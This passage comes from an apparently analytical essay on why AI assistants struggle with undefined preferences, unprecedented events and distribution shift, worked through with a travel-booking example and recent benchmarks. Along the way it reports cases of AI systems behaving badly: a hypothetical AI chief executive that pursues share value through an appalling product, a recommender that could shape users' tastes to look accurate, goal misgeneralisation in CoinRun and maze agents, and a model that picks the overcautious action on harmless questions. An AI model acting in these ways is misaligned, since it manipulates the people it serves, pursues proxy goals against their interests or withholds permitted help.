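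People can supply some of the missing information about their preferences. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied members of a film website who guessed how they would rate films they had not seen and later rated them. The members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their ratings, compared with 0.34 for the website's own recommender and 0.54–0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained. Adding the guesses to all the recommenders' predictions cut the squared error by 26%. The recommenders did as well as people or better on old films with many ratings, and the trained ones ranked a member's films about as well as the member's guesses did. None of the recommenders was a language model, so the study shows that asking people adds information to ratings data, but not that it would add as much to everything a modern assistant can read.

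Asking also has limits, since 98.8% of the website's requests for a guess went unanswered. A user may stop replying to an assistant that asks about everything.

The assumption that only people can supply payoffs is therefore too strong for preferences that most people share. A travel assistant can work out without help that missing a funeral is usually worse than missing a meeting. The assumption holds up better where one person's preferences differ from most people's. The assistant probably has to ask whether a particular traveller would rather miss the funeral than charge a partner's card.

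### Unexpressed and undefined preferences

Asking people what they want works only if they have a preference to report. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are undefined. More feedback helps with the first kind. With the second, there is no answer yet for feedback to uncover, so somebody has to decide how to extend people's existing values.

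A traveller's partner may mind any charge above €500 but never have mentioned it. The assistant can find out by asking. But suppose the traveller has always believed in being there for family funerals, and can now attend only by video. "Being there" used to mean travelling to the place, seeing the service, and letting the family see that the traveller came. Video makes it possible to do some of these without the others. The traveller may never have considered which of them mattered, and so may have no answer when the assistant asks whether video is good enough.

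This is an example of *value splintering*, in which a concept that a value relies on breaks into several in a new setting, so the value no longer determines what to do. Armstrong treats it as part of a wider problem, *model splintering*, in which someone moves to a more detailed description of the world and old concepts no longer fit. For example, the ideal gas law treats all gases alike, while more accurate equations distinguish nitrogen from oxygen. A goal that relies on the old description may carry over to the new one in several ways.

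Suppose a robot learns to sort red cubes from blue eggs. A reward for picking red objects and a reward for picking cubes lead to the same choices until a blue cube turns up. This is the identification problem again, because training never separated colour from shape. Inverse reward design, a method that treats a reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, takes both possibilities into account. More detail doesn't always cause trouble, however. If some of the red cubes turn out to be slightly purple, and no egg is, the robot should still pick the same objects under every sensible version of the reward.

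Armstrong's main example is an AI chief executive trained to maximise the value of a company's stock. It has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and gives prototypes to the shareholders, having planned everything that follows. The public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company closes. But the shareholders now own the only such bears in existence, which bring them prestige and are also good listeners and skilled managers of their social media accounts.

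Two concepts splinter here. A high share price and a benefit to shareholders used to go together, but now the price is zero while the owners gain in other ways. An accountant could try to estimate whether the owners gain overall. It is harder to judge whether making the bears was acceptable, because most people have no settled view on creatures of this kind and would want to know more about whether the bears can suffer before forming one.

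Institutions also face cases that their existing rules don't settle. When southern states seceded in 1860 and 1861, the US Constitution did not clearly settle whether a president could stop them. James Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government had no power to prevent it. Abraham Lincoln claimed war powers and fought. Both presidents extended existing law to a case it had not resolved.

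Armstrong also points out that people usually extend their values to new cases without disaster, although the result may depend on which comparison they think of first. Many errors in new situations involve no splintering. An image classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs may label a white cat a dog, even though people are sure it is a cat. To know how much human feedback can achieve, a developer therefore has to find out whether people are unsure, as well as whether the system is.

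### Preferences that people form as they choose

People seem to work out many of their preferences only when someone asks, so the line between unexpressed and undefined preferences is less clear than these examples suggest. In gambling experiments in the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a bet with a good chance of a small win and another with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the likelier win but put a higher price on the other bet. If they had looked up a stored value for each bet, they should have ranked the bets the same way in both tasks. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference during the task, and that the task affects the result.

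The experiments that Wang and colleagues reanalysed show how large such effects can be. People asked for about 1.7 standard deviations more to sell something than others would pay for it. An irrelevant number shown beforehand shifted people's estimates by about 0.9 standard deviations. So a traveller might refuse to pay €200 to fly tonight, but also refuse to give up a seat tonight for €200. An assistant that asks only about paying for the seat, or only about giving it up, will record a definite payoff that depends on which question it asked.

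Predictions can also influence preferences. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people who were shown a predicted rating moved their own ratings towards it. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, describes two ways a system whose goal is accurate prediction could improve. It could learn what a person likes, or it could repeatedly show the person what it predicts until they come to like it. Someone who measures only the system's accuracy can't tell which happened.

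None of this makes preferences arbitrary. A correlation of 0.69 between the film guesses and the later ratings would be impossible if people made up their tastes afresh each time. Instability in a payoff matters only if it can change the decision. The free seat tomorrow is better whenever the hardship of a night flight with a toddler is above 20. If different ways of asking put that hardship anywhere between 30 and 60, tomorrow's seat is better in every case. If the range is 10 to 40, the assistant's choice of seat depends on how the question is worded.

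### Hard choices

Some philosophers think that a preference can remain open even after a person has all the relevant facts. Suppose a traveller can reach only one of two events on Saturday, an old friend's funeral or a sister's wedding, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a €20 cheaper fare to the wedding should settle it, but for most people it wouldn't. The philosopher Ruth Chang concludes from cases like this that two options can be *on a par*, meaning they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal.

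*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) argues that machine learning is limited because a learned reward cannot represent two options that are on a par, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Training requires an objective that produces a single number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Behaviour won't reveal parity between options either. According to Villiger, someone who commits to one of two such options will tend to choose it again, as if they had preferred it from the start, while someone who drifts into one may choose the other next time, as if they were indifferent. In both cases the system would learn a preference or an indifference that the person never had. Villiger adds that parity typically arises in major decisions, such as the choice between two careers, where mistaking it for an ordinary preference does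 the most damage.

Parity is controversial, and other philosophers explain hard choices by vagueness, values that can't be compared, or ignorance. If the reason is ignorance, better information could still settle the choice. Goodman's objection is also weaker against a system that gives each option a range of payoffs. If the wedding is worth between 50 and 90 and the funeral between 55 and 85, a slightly cheaper fare doesn't decide between them, and the traveller agrees. Such a system could represent a hard choice but would still have no grounds for making it on the traveller's behalf. Villiger suggests that an AI could flag possible cases of parity by looking for values that differ in kind, with neither dominating, and for data that fit several explanations equally well.

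### Transformative choices

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls a choice *transformative* when people can't know what an outcome is like until they experience it, and the experience may also change what they value. The standard example is becoming a parent. Someone who enjoys parties now may prefer evenings at home once they have a child, and can't tell beforehand how good that life will be for them.

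Villiger argues that an AI system trained on the experience of millions of parents could not fill this gap, because the necessary data do not exist. A system can learn to predict whether a released prisoner will reoffend because court records can show who did. To predict how good parenthood would be for someone, the system would need records of how good parenthood had been for other people, on a scale that allows comparison between people. The utilities of decision theory have no natural zero or unit, so a utility of 40 means as little as a temperature of 40 without a scale. Converting between two people's scales would take at least two shared reference points, which nobody seems to have.

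Ratings from 1 to 7 are easier to collect, but two people may mean different things by a 6, and liking an outcome is only part of its value. Other people's choices don't help, because they didn't know what parenthood would be like when they chose it. Personal data might show that someone watches a lot of baby videos, but a system can infer that they would value parenthood only by generalising from other people. The prediction then rests either on other people's values about parenthood or on the person's own values about something else.

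This argument seems too strong for many new experiences. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicted their reaction to an event better from a stranger's report of it than from information about the event itself. The strangers' ratings were informative even though nobody had matched one person's rating scale to another's. Other people's experience may therefore be useful, though imperfect, evidence about parenthood too.

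Even with an accurate prediction of how parenthood would change a person's values, someone has to decide how much weight to give the person's present values relative to their future ones. That is a moral question, and it can't be answered from records of how parents felt after having children.

The issue has already come up in medicine, where major treatments can be transformative. Bioethicists have proposed a personalised predictor that would use a patient's emails and social media posts to help others choose treatment when the patient can't. One bioethicist has suggested that the predictor might also help justify overruling a patient who can still decide, but whose decision conflicts with their deeper commitments. On Villiger's account, the values used to overrule the patient could be mostly those of similar people.

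## Probabilities for events without a record

An assistant that knew exactly what the traveller wanted would still need probabilities. In the example of the cancelled flight, the choice of seat depends on c, the probability that the airline cancels tonight's ticket because an AI agent booked it. The free seat tomorrow is better if c exceeds 5%. The usual way to estimate a probability is to count how often something happened in similar cases, but on the day United's ban took effect, there were no similar cases to count.

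Past cases also provide no frequency when familiar features combine for the first time, even without a new rule. A log may show how often storms cancel flights and how often travellers miss an onward train. If no past trip involved both a storm and a train on a separate ticket, the log contains no frequency for the combination.

### Ways to fill the gap

One way a system can still estimate the probability of an event without a record is to treat it as a combination of independent events and multiply their probabilities. Suppose the free seat is on the first of three flights that would reach the funeral in time, and the assistant can move the traveller to the next flight whenever one fails. Each flight fails on 10% of days, but the assistant has no record of how often they fail together. If it assumes independence, it will estimate the chance that all three fail as 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one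 in a thousand.

Now suppose that storms hit the airport on 10% of days. Each flight fails 82% of the time on those days and 2% of the time on other days, and apart from the weather the failures are unrelated. Each flight still fails on 10% of days overall, but the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.82³ + 0.9 × 0.02³ ≈ 0.055

This is about one in 18, or 55 times the first estimate. The error changes the decision. If reaching the funeral on the free ticket is worth 100 and missing it is worth −300, tomorrow's flights look worth 99.6 when we assume independence, but they are worth about 78. The paid seat tonight is better because it is worth 80.

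According to *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025), a similar mistake contributed to the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007. Faulty models assumed that defaults on high-risk loans could not become highly correlated.

Another method is to use the frequency from similar cases, but someone has to decide which cases are similar. For c, the candidates include all tickets that United has cancelled for breach of contract, all airline rules about who may book, and all websites' bans on automated users. If the enforcement rates in these groups were 0.1%, 3% and 20%, the choice of seat would depend on which group was used.

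A system can also start from a *prior*, a probability it holds before seeing any data. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, estimates the probability of an event that occurred s times in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no bookings, it estimates c at 50%, and the estimate falls below 5% after 19 bookings without a cancellation. The rule assumes that every value of c was initially equally plausible. Someone who started with a guess of 10%, and gave it as much weight as ten bookings, would use (s + 1)/(n + 10) instead and get below 5% after 11 bookings without a cancellation.

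### How deep the ignorance goes

After 1,000 bookings and ten cancellations, both formulas give a c of about 1.1%. The ban is a known event with an unknown rate, and the choice of prior will become unimportant as its record grows.

Some events never build up a record. Suppose the assistant also needs the probability that a court will suspend the ban before the traveller flies home next week. Treating "suspended" and "not suspended" as equally likely gives 50%. Treating "suspended for everyone", "suspended for some" and "not suspended" as equally likely gives a 67% chance of some kind of suspension. Both numbers depend on an arbitrary choice about how to divide the possibilities, and more booking data won't show which number is better.

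Other events aren't on anyone's list. A developer listing the risks of air travel in 2019 would have included storms and strikes, but probably not an airline banning AI agents. The formula for the best action sums p(θ) · u(x, θ) over the listed states θ, so leaving a state out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* gave this approach its best-known justification, recognised the limitation. He used the term *small world* for a description that leaves out distinctions a fuller one would include. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook needs to consider only two states for that decision: the sixth egg is good, or it is rotten. Savage thought it ridiculous to plan a whole life by considering every possible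 state and policy in advance, and he thought nobody could plan even a picnic that way.

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, which people can measure, from *uncertainty*, which they can't. *Knightian uncertainty* now means uncertainty that nobody can give a well-founded probability. The term covers both the court ruling and the ban that nobody imagined, though the two call for different remedies. A well-informed forecaster might give a useful probability for the ruling, but people can't request a forecast of an event they haven't thought of.

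### Adding a possibility to the list

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities when people learn something about possibilities they have already listed. It doesn't cover adding a new possibility. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this called *reverse Bayesianism*. Under this rule, when someone discovers a new possibility, the old ones should keep the same probabilities relative to each other.

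Suppose the assistant gave tonight's passenger a 90% chance of boarding normally, a 6% chance of losing the flight to bad weather and a 4% chance of losing the seat to overbooking. It then learns about the ban and estimates a 10% chance that the ticket is void. The other probabilities shrink by a tenth, to 81%, 5.4% and 3.6%, so boarding normally is still 15 times as likely as losing the flight to bad weather.

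The rule gives no way to work out the 10%, which is the number the assistant most needs. It can also give the wrong answer if the discovery is evidence about the old possibilities. For instance, if the ban drives away travellers who use AI agents, overbooking becomes less likely, but the weather stays the same.

A careful planner could include a state called "something else" from the start. The planner can estimate its probability from the missing mass, as long as cases keep coming from the same distribution. But the planner can't work out its payoff, because "something else" could be a free upgrade or a void ticket.

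### Why reinforcement learning may leave out surprises

Lehman and colleagues argue that the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, excludes Knightian uncertainty. In the standard model, a system observes the current state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Fixed rules determine the reward and the next state, and training searches for the behaviour with the highest expected reward under those rules. Most versions also assume that the system will be used in the environment it trained in. Such a model assigns no probability, not even a small one, to an airline deciding to rewrite its contract.

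Training can make a system more fragile, because it rewards whatever works best while the rules stay the same. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination. This may be slightly better in normal conditions, but a reserve gives the crew more options when something unexpected happens.

Researchers have tried to relax the assumption, for example by varying the training environment at random or by training on a family of tasks. Lehman and colleagues object that somebody still has to choose the variations. A developer in 2019 could have generated millions of trips with random fares, delays and weather without including one ban on AI agents.

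Lehman and colleagues call this approach *anticipate-and-train*. People collect problems, add others that they expect to arise, train a single system on all of them and then release it into a changing world. The paper contrasts this with *diversify-and-filter*, which they see in evolution, science and market competition. Many different ways of coping exist at once, unpredicted events eliminate some of them, and new variations keep appearing. Evolution works without calculating probabilities, yet some organisms do well in places unlike any their ancestors lived in. Zebra mussels, for example, reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and outcompeted native species.

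The mussels are a favourable example, since we don't hear about the species that died in the tanks. Past survival also doesn't guarantee future survival, as trilobites lasted for over 200 million years before they went extinct. Filtering also depends on failures, and a company can't release a thousand different travel assistants and keep the ones whose users reach the funerals they're travelling to. It could test the assistants in a simulation, but someone would have to think of the surprises to include.

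The argument shows that the theory offers no guarantee in a changed world, but not that trained systems will fail there. Lehman and colleagues accept that large models have surprising abilities and that their failures keep changing, but they doubt that scale alone will solve the problem.

### Does every event have a probability?

Some economists reject Knight's distinction. Milton Friedman thought we can treat people as if they assigned "numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". One way to find these probabilities is to offer bets. Someone who would pay at most €8 for a ticket that pays €100 if a court suspends the ban is acting as if the probability of a suspension were 8%.

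People's bets don't always fit this picture. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black. No single probability explains both choices, because red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely in the second urn.

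Even if everyone's bets were consistent, the probabilities behind them could be badly wrong. A neural network can also produce a probability for any input, but Lehman and colleagues see no theoretical reason to expect sensible answers far from its training data. Friedman's word "conceivable" excludes events nobody has thought of.

A more practical reply is that language models learn from much more than records of one task. A model that has read about airline contracts, bans on automated users and lawsuits over both has some basis for estimating how strictly United will enforce its rule. If broad pretraining gives models a useful prior, they should be able to forecast events that happen after their training data ends.

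### Forecasts of real events

ForecastBench tests how well AI systems estimate the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet. Some questions come from data series, such as share prices. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off events. The test compares the systems with *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On market questions, a system from Cassi AI became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

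The superforecasters still led overall that month. Lightning Rod, an AI forecasting company, reported a score of 69.3 for them and 67.7 for its own model, on a scale where perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this extrapolation, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result. The systems also receive the current market price with each market question. In August 2026, Dominus calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 entrants had scored worse than the price they were given and that none had reliably beaten it. A system could therefore do well on one-off events largely by copying other people's judgement.

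The forecasting platform Metaculus makes copying harder. In its tournaments, ten professional forecasters, working as a team, face the ten best bots, which can't see the professionals' forecasts. On a yes/no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities the bots and the humans gave to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, roughly equivalent to giving the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they averaged −0.26 in the summer of 2026, which was not significantly different from zero. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

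Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, separated what models had learned in training from what they could look up. They asked 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, let models search only for material published before then, and blocked known prediction-market sites. Without searching, the best model scored 55 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. With searching, the leading models scored 57–58, and on 54 questions that also had a market price, the best three did slightly better than the market. Pretraining was therefore of some use as a prior, and current evidence improved on it. The scores are low partly because many questions were close calls, such as whether economic growth would exceed the previous quarter's. Even so, on about a quarter of the questions the models did worse on average than a constant 50%.

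Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that giving some earlier models news articles made their forecasts worse in certain domains. One reason was that the models gave too much weight to rumours.

Still, these results are evidence that some one-off events can be given well-founded probabilities. If forecasts of elections and product launches were arbitrary, skilled people and models would not keep scoring better than a forecast of 50% for every event.

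### Questions with little precedent

Elections and product launches have many precedents, even if each happens only once. Metaculus tells its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This prior is sensible when most questions resolve to "no", as 67% of the yes/no questions did in spring 2026, but it does worst when something unprecedented happens.

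AI progress is an example. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. In September, the AI company OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. One surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists a series of errors in the same direction. Todd made a more optimistic forecast than most, predicting that AI would score 32% on a difficult mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. These errors aren't independent, because anyone who underestimates the overall pace of AI progress will get many such questions wrong.

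Simulations allow a more direct test, because researchers can replay the same world many times to measure how likely an event was. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models written reports on simulated worlds and compared their forecasts with the results of 1,000 replays. In a city simulator, a set of rare events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. An assistant that made this error about United's ban could easily choose the wrong seat. If c is really 1.5%, the paid seat is worth 74 and the free one 60, but an assistant that puts c at 10% will value the paid seat at only 40 and choose the free one.

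Lee and colleagues asked models for a forecast in a strategy game, revealed one more fact about what happened, and asked again. This is close to what an assistant faces when a familiar case has one unfamiliar feature. When the fact made a real difference, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Averaged over all the questions, the new fact did not improve their accuracy. The models ran on their lowest reasoning settings, so they might do better with more reasoning.

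Models can also underestimate rare events. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a much older model, on whether conflicts would escalate. In 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, GPT-4o missed all five escalations. A simple statistical model without country information caught all five but also raised about 17 false alarms.

In all of these tests, someone else had already thought of the event and written the question. A model asked how likely United is to cancel a ticket booked by an AI agent can search for the contract and make a reasonable estimate. The travel assistant is told only to sort out the trip, so it has to think of asking whether the airline accepts bookings from AI agents.

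## Judging by similarity to past cases

Even an assistant that thinks of the right question has to answer it from what it learned from past cases. Premise 3 is that a system responds to a new situation much as it learned to respond to the most similar ones. Premise 4 is that this works less well the more the new situation differs from the training cases. Both premises depend on what counts as similar.

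### The nearest past case

The simplest learner of this kind is *nearest neighbour*. It stores every past case with the right action. For a new case, it measures the distance to each stored case and copies the action from the closest one. If the features are all yes/no, the distance can be the number of features on which two cases differ.

Suppose an assistant has stored two cases and meets a third. In each of the three, tomorrow's flight has a 10% chance of failing.

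| | Funeral | Colleague on same flight | Hotel gives no refunds | Traveller out of reach | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past case 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | free seat tomorrow |
| Past case 2 | yes | no | no | no | paid seat tonight |
| New case | yes | yes | yes | yes | paid seat tonight |

The new case differs from case 1 in one feature and from case 2 in three. Nearest neighbour therefore copies case 1 and takes the free seat, which was right in case 1 but is the worse choice for someone going to a funeral.

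A measure of distance that counted the funeral as much as five other features would fix this error, because the new case would then be closer to case 2. But no fixed set of weights suits every trip. When tomorrow's flight had only a 2% chance of failing, the free seat was the better choice even for a funeral, so in that situation the funeral should not affect the choice of seat.

More data also helps. In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, as the number of stored cases grows without limit, nearest neighbour's error rate falls to at most twice the lowest rate any method could achieve. Their proof assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the stored ones. The number of cases needed for good results can also grow very fast with the number of features.

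### How a neural network learns what is similar

A neural network learns its own measure of similarity. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last layer uses the list it receives to compute a score for each possible answer. Similar lists get similar scores, so training has to make the lists less similar for cases that need different answers. After training, an email about a burial may produce nearly the same list as an email about a funeral, even though the two share few words.

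Training teaches a model to tell cases apart only when doing so improves its answers. If every airline in the training cases accepted bookings from AI agents, telling apart the airlines that might one day refuse would not have improved its answers. A language model may still tell them apart because of what it learned from other text.

Premise 3 is therefore false if it means that a network looks up the closest past case. It is more plausible if it means that cases with similar internal lists get similar answers. On that reading, the system will go wrong if its lists leave out an important difference between cases.

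### What it means to be far from the data

Researchers disagree about whether networks ever have to go beyond their training data. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) say a system interpolates when a new point falls inside the *convex hull* of its training data and extrapolates when the point falls outside. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them. On a line, it runs from the smallest point to the largest, and on a flat surface, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

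When data has many dimensions, almost every new point falls outside the hull of the training points. If points are spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside only if there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is about 50 for 20 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100. Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained image network that represents each image as a list of 512 numbers. When they used 10 of those numbers, picked at random, 90% of test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 30 numbers, only 1% did. They conclude that successful systems extrapolate nearly all the time, so extrapolation can't be a sign of failure.

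Cases with only yes/no features are an extreme example. Each possible case is a corner of a cube with as many dimensions as there are features, and no corner is an average of other corners. Every combination missing from the log is therefore outside the hull, even if it differs from a logged case only in whether the hotel gives refunds.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that a network uses fewer dimensions than the length of its internal list suggests. In small networks that recognised handwritten digits or everyday objects, the last hidden layer produced 128 numbers. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress these into a few numbers and rebuild the original list from them. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the accuracy almost unchanged, and nearly all the test images fell inside the hull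 in that compressed space.

The two results are compatible because they concern different spaces. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that when the compressed list had 16 numbers, about half the test images fell inside the hull, but being inside it was a poor guide to which images the network got right. Distance to the nearest training image was a better guide, and this pattern was stronger in more accurate networks. *Deep Learning Generalization, Extrapolation, and Over-parameterization* (2022) adds that test images lie outside the hull, but random points lie much farther from it.

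So a situation can have a new combination of raw features and still be easy, if the network represents it as close to cases it handles well. This weakens the argument from the number of possible situations, since most unseen combinations may be close to a familiar one. But these experiments tested only images from the same collections as the training images. A network may also represent a case as familiar because the network has ignored the one feature that makes the case different.

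*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) introduces the term *hyperpolation* for generalising into a dimension along which the data never varied. An assistant trained before November 2026 has to do this when dealing with United's ban.

### Features that come apart

Many failures involve features that occurred together in training but later occur apart. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) gives the example of an image classifier that fails to recognise cows on a beach because it learned to rely on backgrounds such as grass. Grass is a *shortcut*, a feature that accompanies the right answer in training but isn't what makes it right. As long as the cows are in fields, a classifier that relies on the grass can score as well as one that relies on the animal.

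Varied training data can expose a shortcut. In one experiment in the same paper, colour predicted a handwritten digit's label better than shape did, but how much better varied between training sets. The researchers penalised the network for doing better on one set than another, which led it to rely on shape. Shape still worked when they reversed the link between colour and label. The method needs training sets in which the shortcut varies, and the paper notes that no method can generalise to every possible new setting. Developers also can't list all the shortcuts to vary. According to *SPELUNKA* (2026), finding the shortcuts that large models of images and text have learned remains an open problem.

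A system can also keep its skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. In a well-known 2022 experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes this result and two similar ones. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained where chests outnumbered keys, collected every key even when it needed only half of them.

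*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the risk with two numbers. α (alpha) is the share of training cases in which the intended goal and the substitute goal call for different behaviour, and β (beta) is the same share after release. Suppose a travel assistant has learned to book the earliest arrival, which suits the traveller in all but one of 10,000 training cases. If an early arrival is wrong for one traveller in ten after release, perhaps because more families start using the service, the error rate rises from 0.01% to 10%, even though the assistant is as skilled at booking as before.

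Agents' choices can remain mostly consistent when their old goal is missing. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some of them with a second object as a later goal. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 new settings. The researchers assigned each object a single score, and for about 90% of the pairs they had held back, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

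The agents usually relied more on shape than on colour, although the training goal had both. They also kept valuing features from the first training stage after the second, even when the second goal lacked those features. If the two goals shared a feature, agents learned to value the second goal's new feature less than they otherwise would have. So the order in which a travel assistant learns to value speed and comfort may matter, though a language model may behave differently from these small agents in mazes.

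### Predicting a choice from past behaviour

Brown and Young could test their agents in hundreds of new mazes, but people have often seen a system only in its old environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out what an observer can infer in that case. They assume that the system knows the effects of its actions in the old environment and always takes the action its internal model of the world predicts will do best.

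In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. So far B has worked more often. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug. That drug gives everyone a blood pressure that only 40% of patients had before. Two models of the world fit all the existing data but make different predictions about what happens next.

| Share of patients with a good result | Treatment A | Treatment B |
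|---|---|---|
| Existing patients | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, according to model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, according to model 2 | 80% | 40% |

The models agree about the patients who already had this blood pressure but differ about the other 60%, because nobody has seen how those patients respond once their blood pressure changes. An AI that had learned model 1 would prescribe B and one that had learned model 2 would prescribe A, though the two AIs could have behaved identically in the past.

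An observer can sometimes rule out an action, especially if the new conditions were already common in the old data or the AI has learned the effects of its actions in several environments. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about certain variables has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any action, whatever the past data looks like. Information about the new environment, such as the ages and blood pressures of the new patients, can make some prediction possible.

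This result limits what people can predict from behaviour alone, but it doesn't imply that the system will choose badly. The proof also includes every model of the world that fits the data, however contrived, while real training probably favours some over others. The result gives the travel assistant a reason to read the airline's new booking rules, because knowing only that the rules are new is much less useful.

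The more capable a system is, the more confident we can be that its model of the world is accurate. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a proof that an agent which performs well across a wide enough range of changes must have learned the true causes and effects in its environment. But we still wouldn't know the agent's goal, since it could understand coins, walls and obstacles perfectly and still go to the right-hand wall instead of the coin.

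### Near-identical cases and current models

In February 2026, people on social media shared a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots recommended walking. The question resembles many others about short trips, where walking is sensible, but here the car has to be there to be washed.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance of a trip that requires the car from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared seven models' answers with those for a trip to a coffee shop. A model that properly accounted for the need for the car would favour driving at every distance. Instead, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the need for the car shifted the answers towards driving by a roughly constant amount. In six of the models, this shift was too small to outweigh the preference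 for walking at short distances, so they began to favour driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

They also built 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes a hidden requirement and reverses the right action. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. When the requirement applied, the ten models tested chose correctly 80–100% of the time. When it didn't, they still acted as if it did in 12–39% of trials, compared with 10% for the human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a requirement that applied, but in 19 pairs it usually chose the more cautious action for both versions. It would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that included only the versions where the requirement applied.

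The human figure is somewhat inflated because the same raters' answers determined which pairs went into the test. Even so, one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was slightly better than the raters at telling the paired cases apart.

In a higher-stakes example from medical ethics, researchers took the familiar dilemma of parents who refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds, and changed it so that the parents had already agreed. *Like Humans, AI Can Jump to Conclusions* (Mount Sinai, 2025) reports that many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal, which would have been the right answer to the original dilemma.

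Such errors don't always come from missing knowledge. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that were impossible to carry out but looked like calculation problems because they were full of numbers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The researchers had selected requests that made models fail, so this result doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use. Models that had failed could often supply the underlying fact when asked about it without the misleading task.

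Wu and colleagues report that adding a short instruction greatly reduces the failures. But all their requests contain a trap, so a model could score better just by treating more requests as suspect. Li and colleagues used paired cases to test three prompts on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved a model's ability to tell the cases apart, and the gain was just four percentage points.

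The strongest models of December 2026 are newer than these and may do better. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra still often followed a user's stored preference when the circumstances called for something else.

### When a familiar rule stops working

A past case can also mislead because the world has changed since. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a puzzle world where the right action can be calculated exactly. A key normally opens a chest 80% of the time. In 5% of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and a hammer does. One failure with the key raises the chance that the lock has changed from 5% to 21%, and a second raises it to 57%. When only one attempt is left, the hammer is the better choice if that chance exceeds about 44%, so a good player tries the key twice before switching to the hammer.

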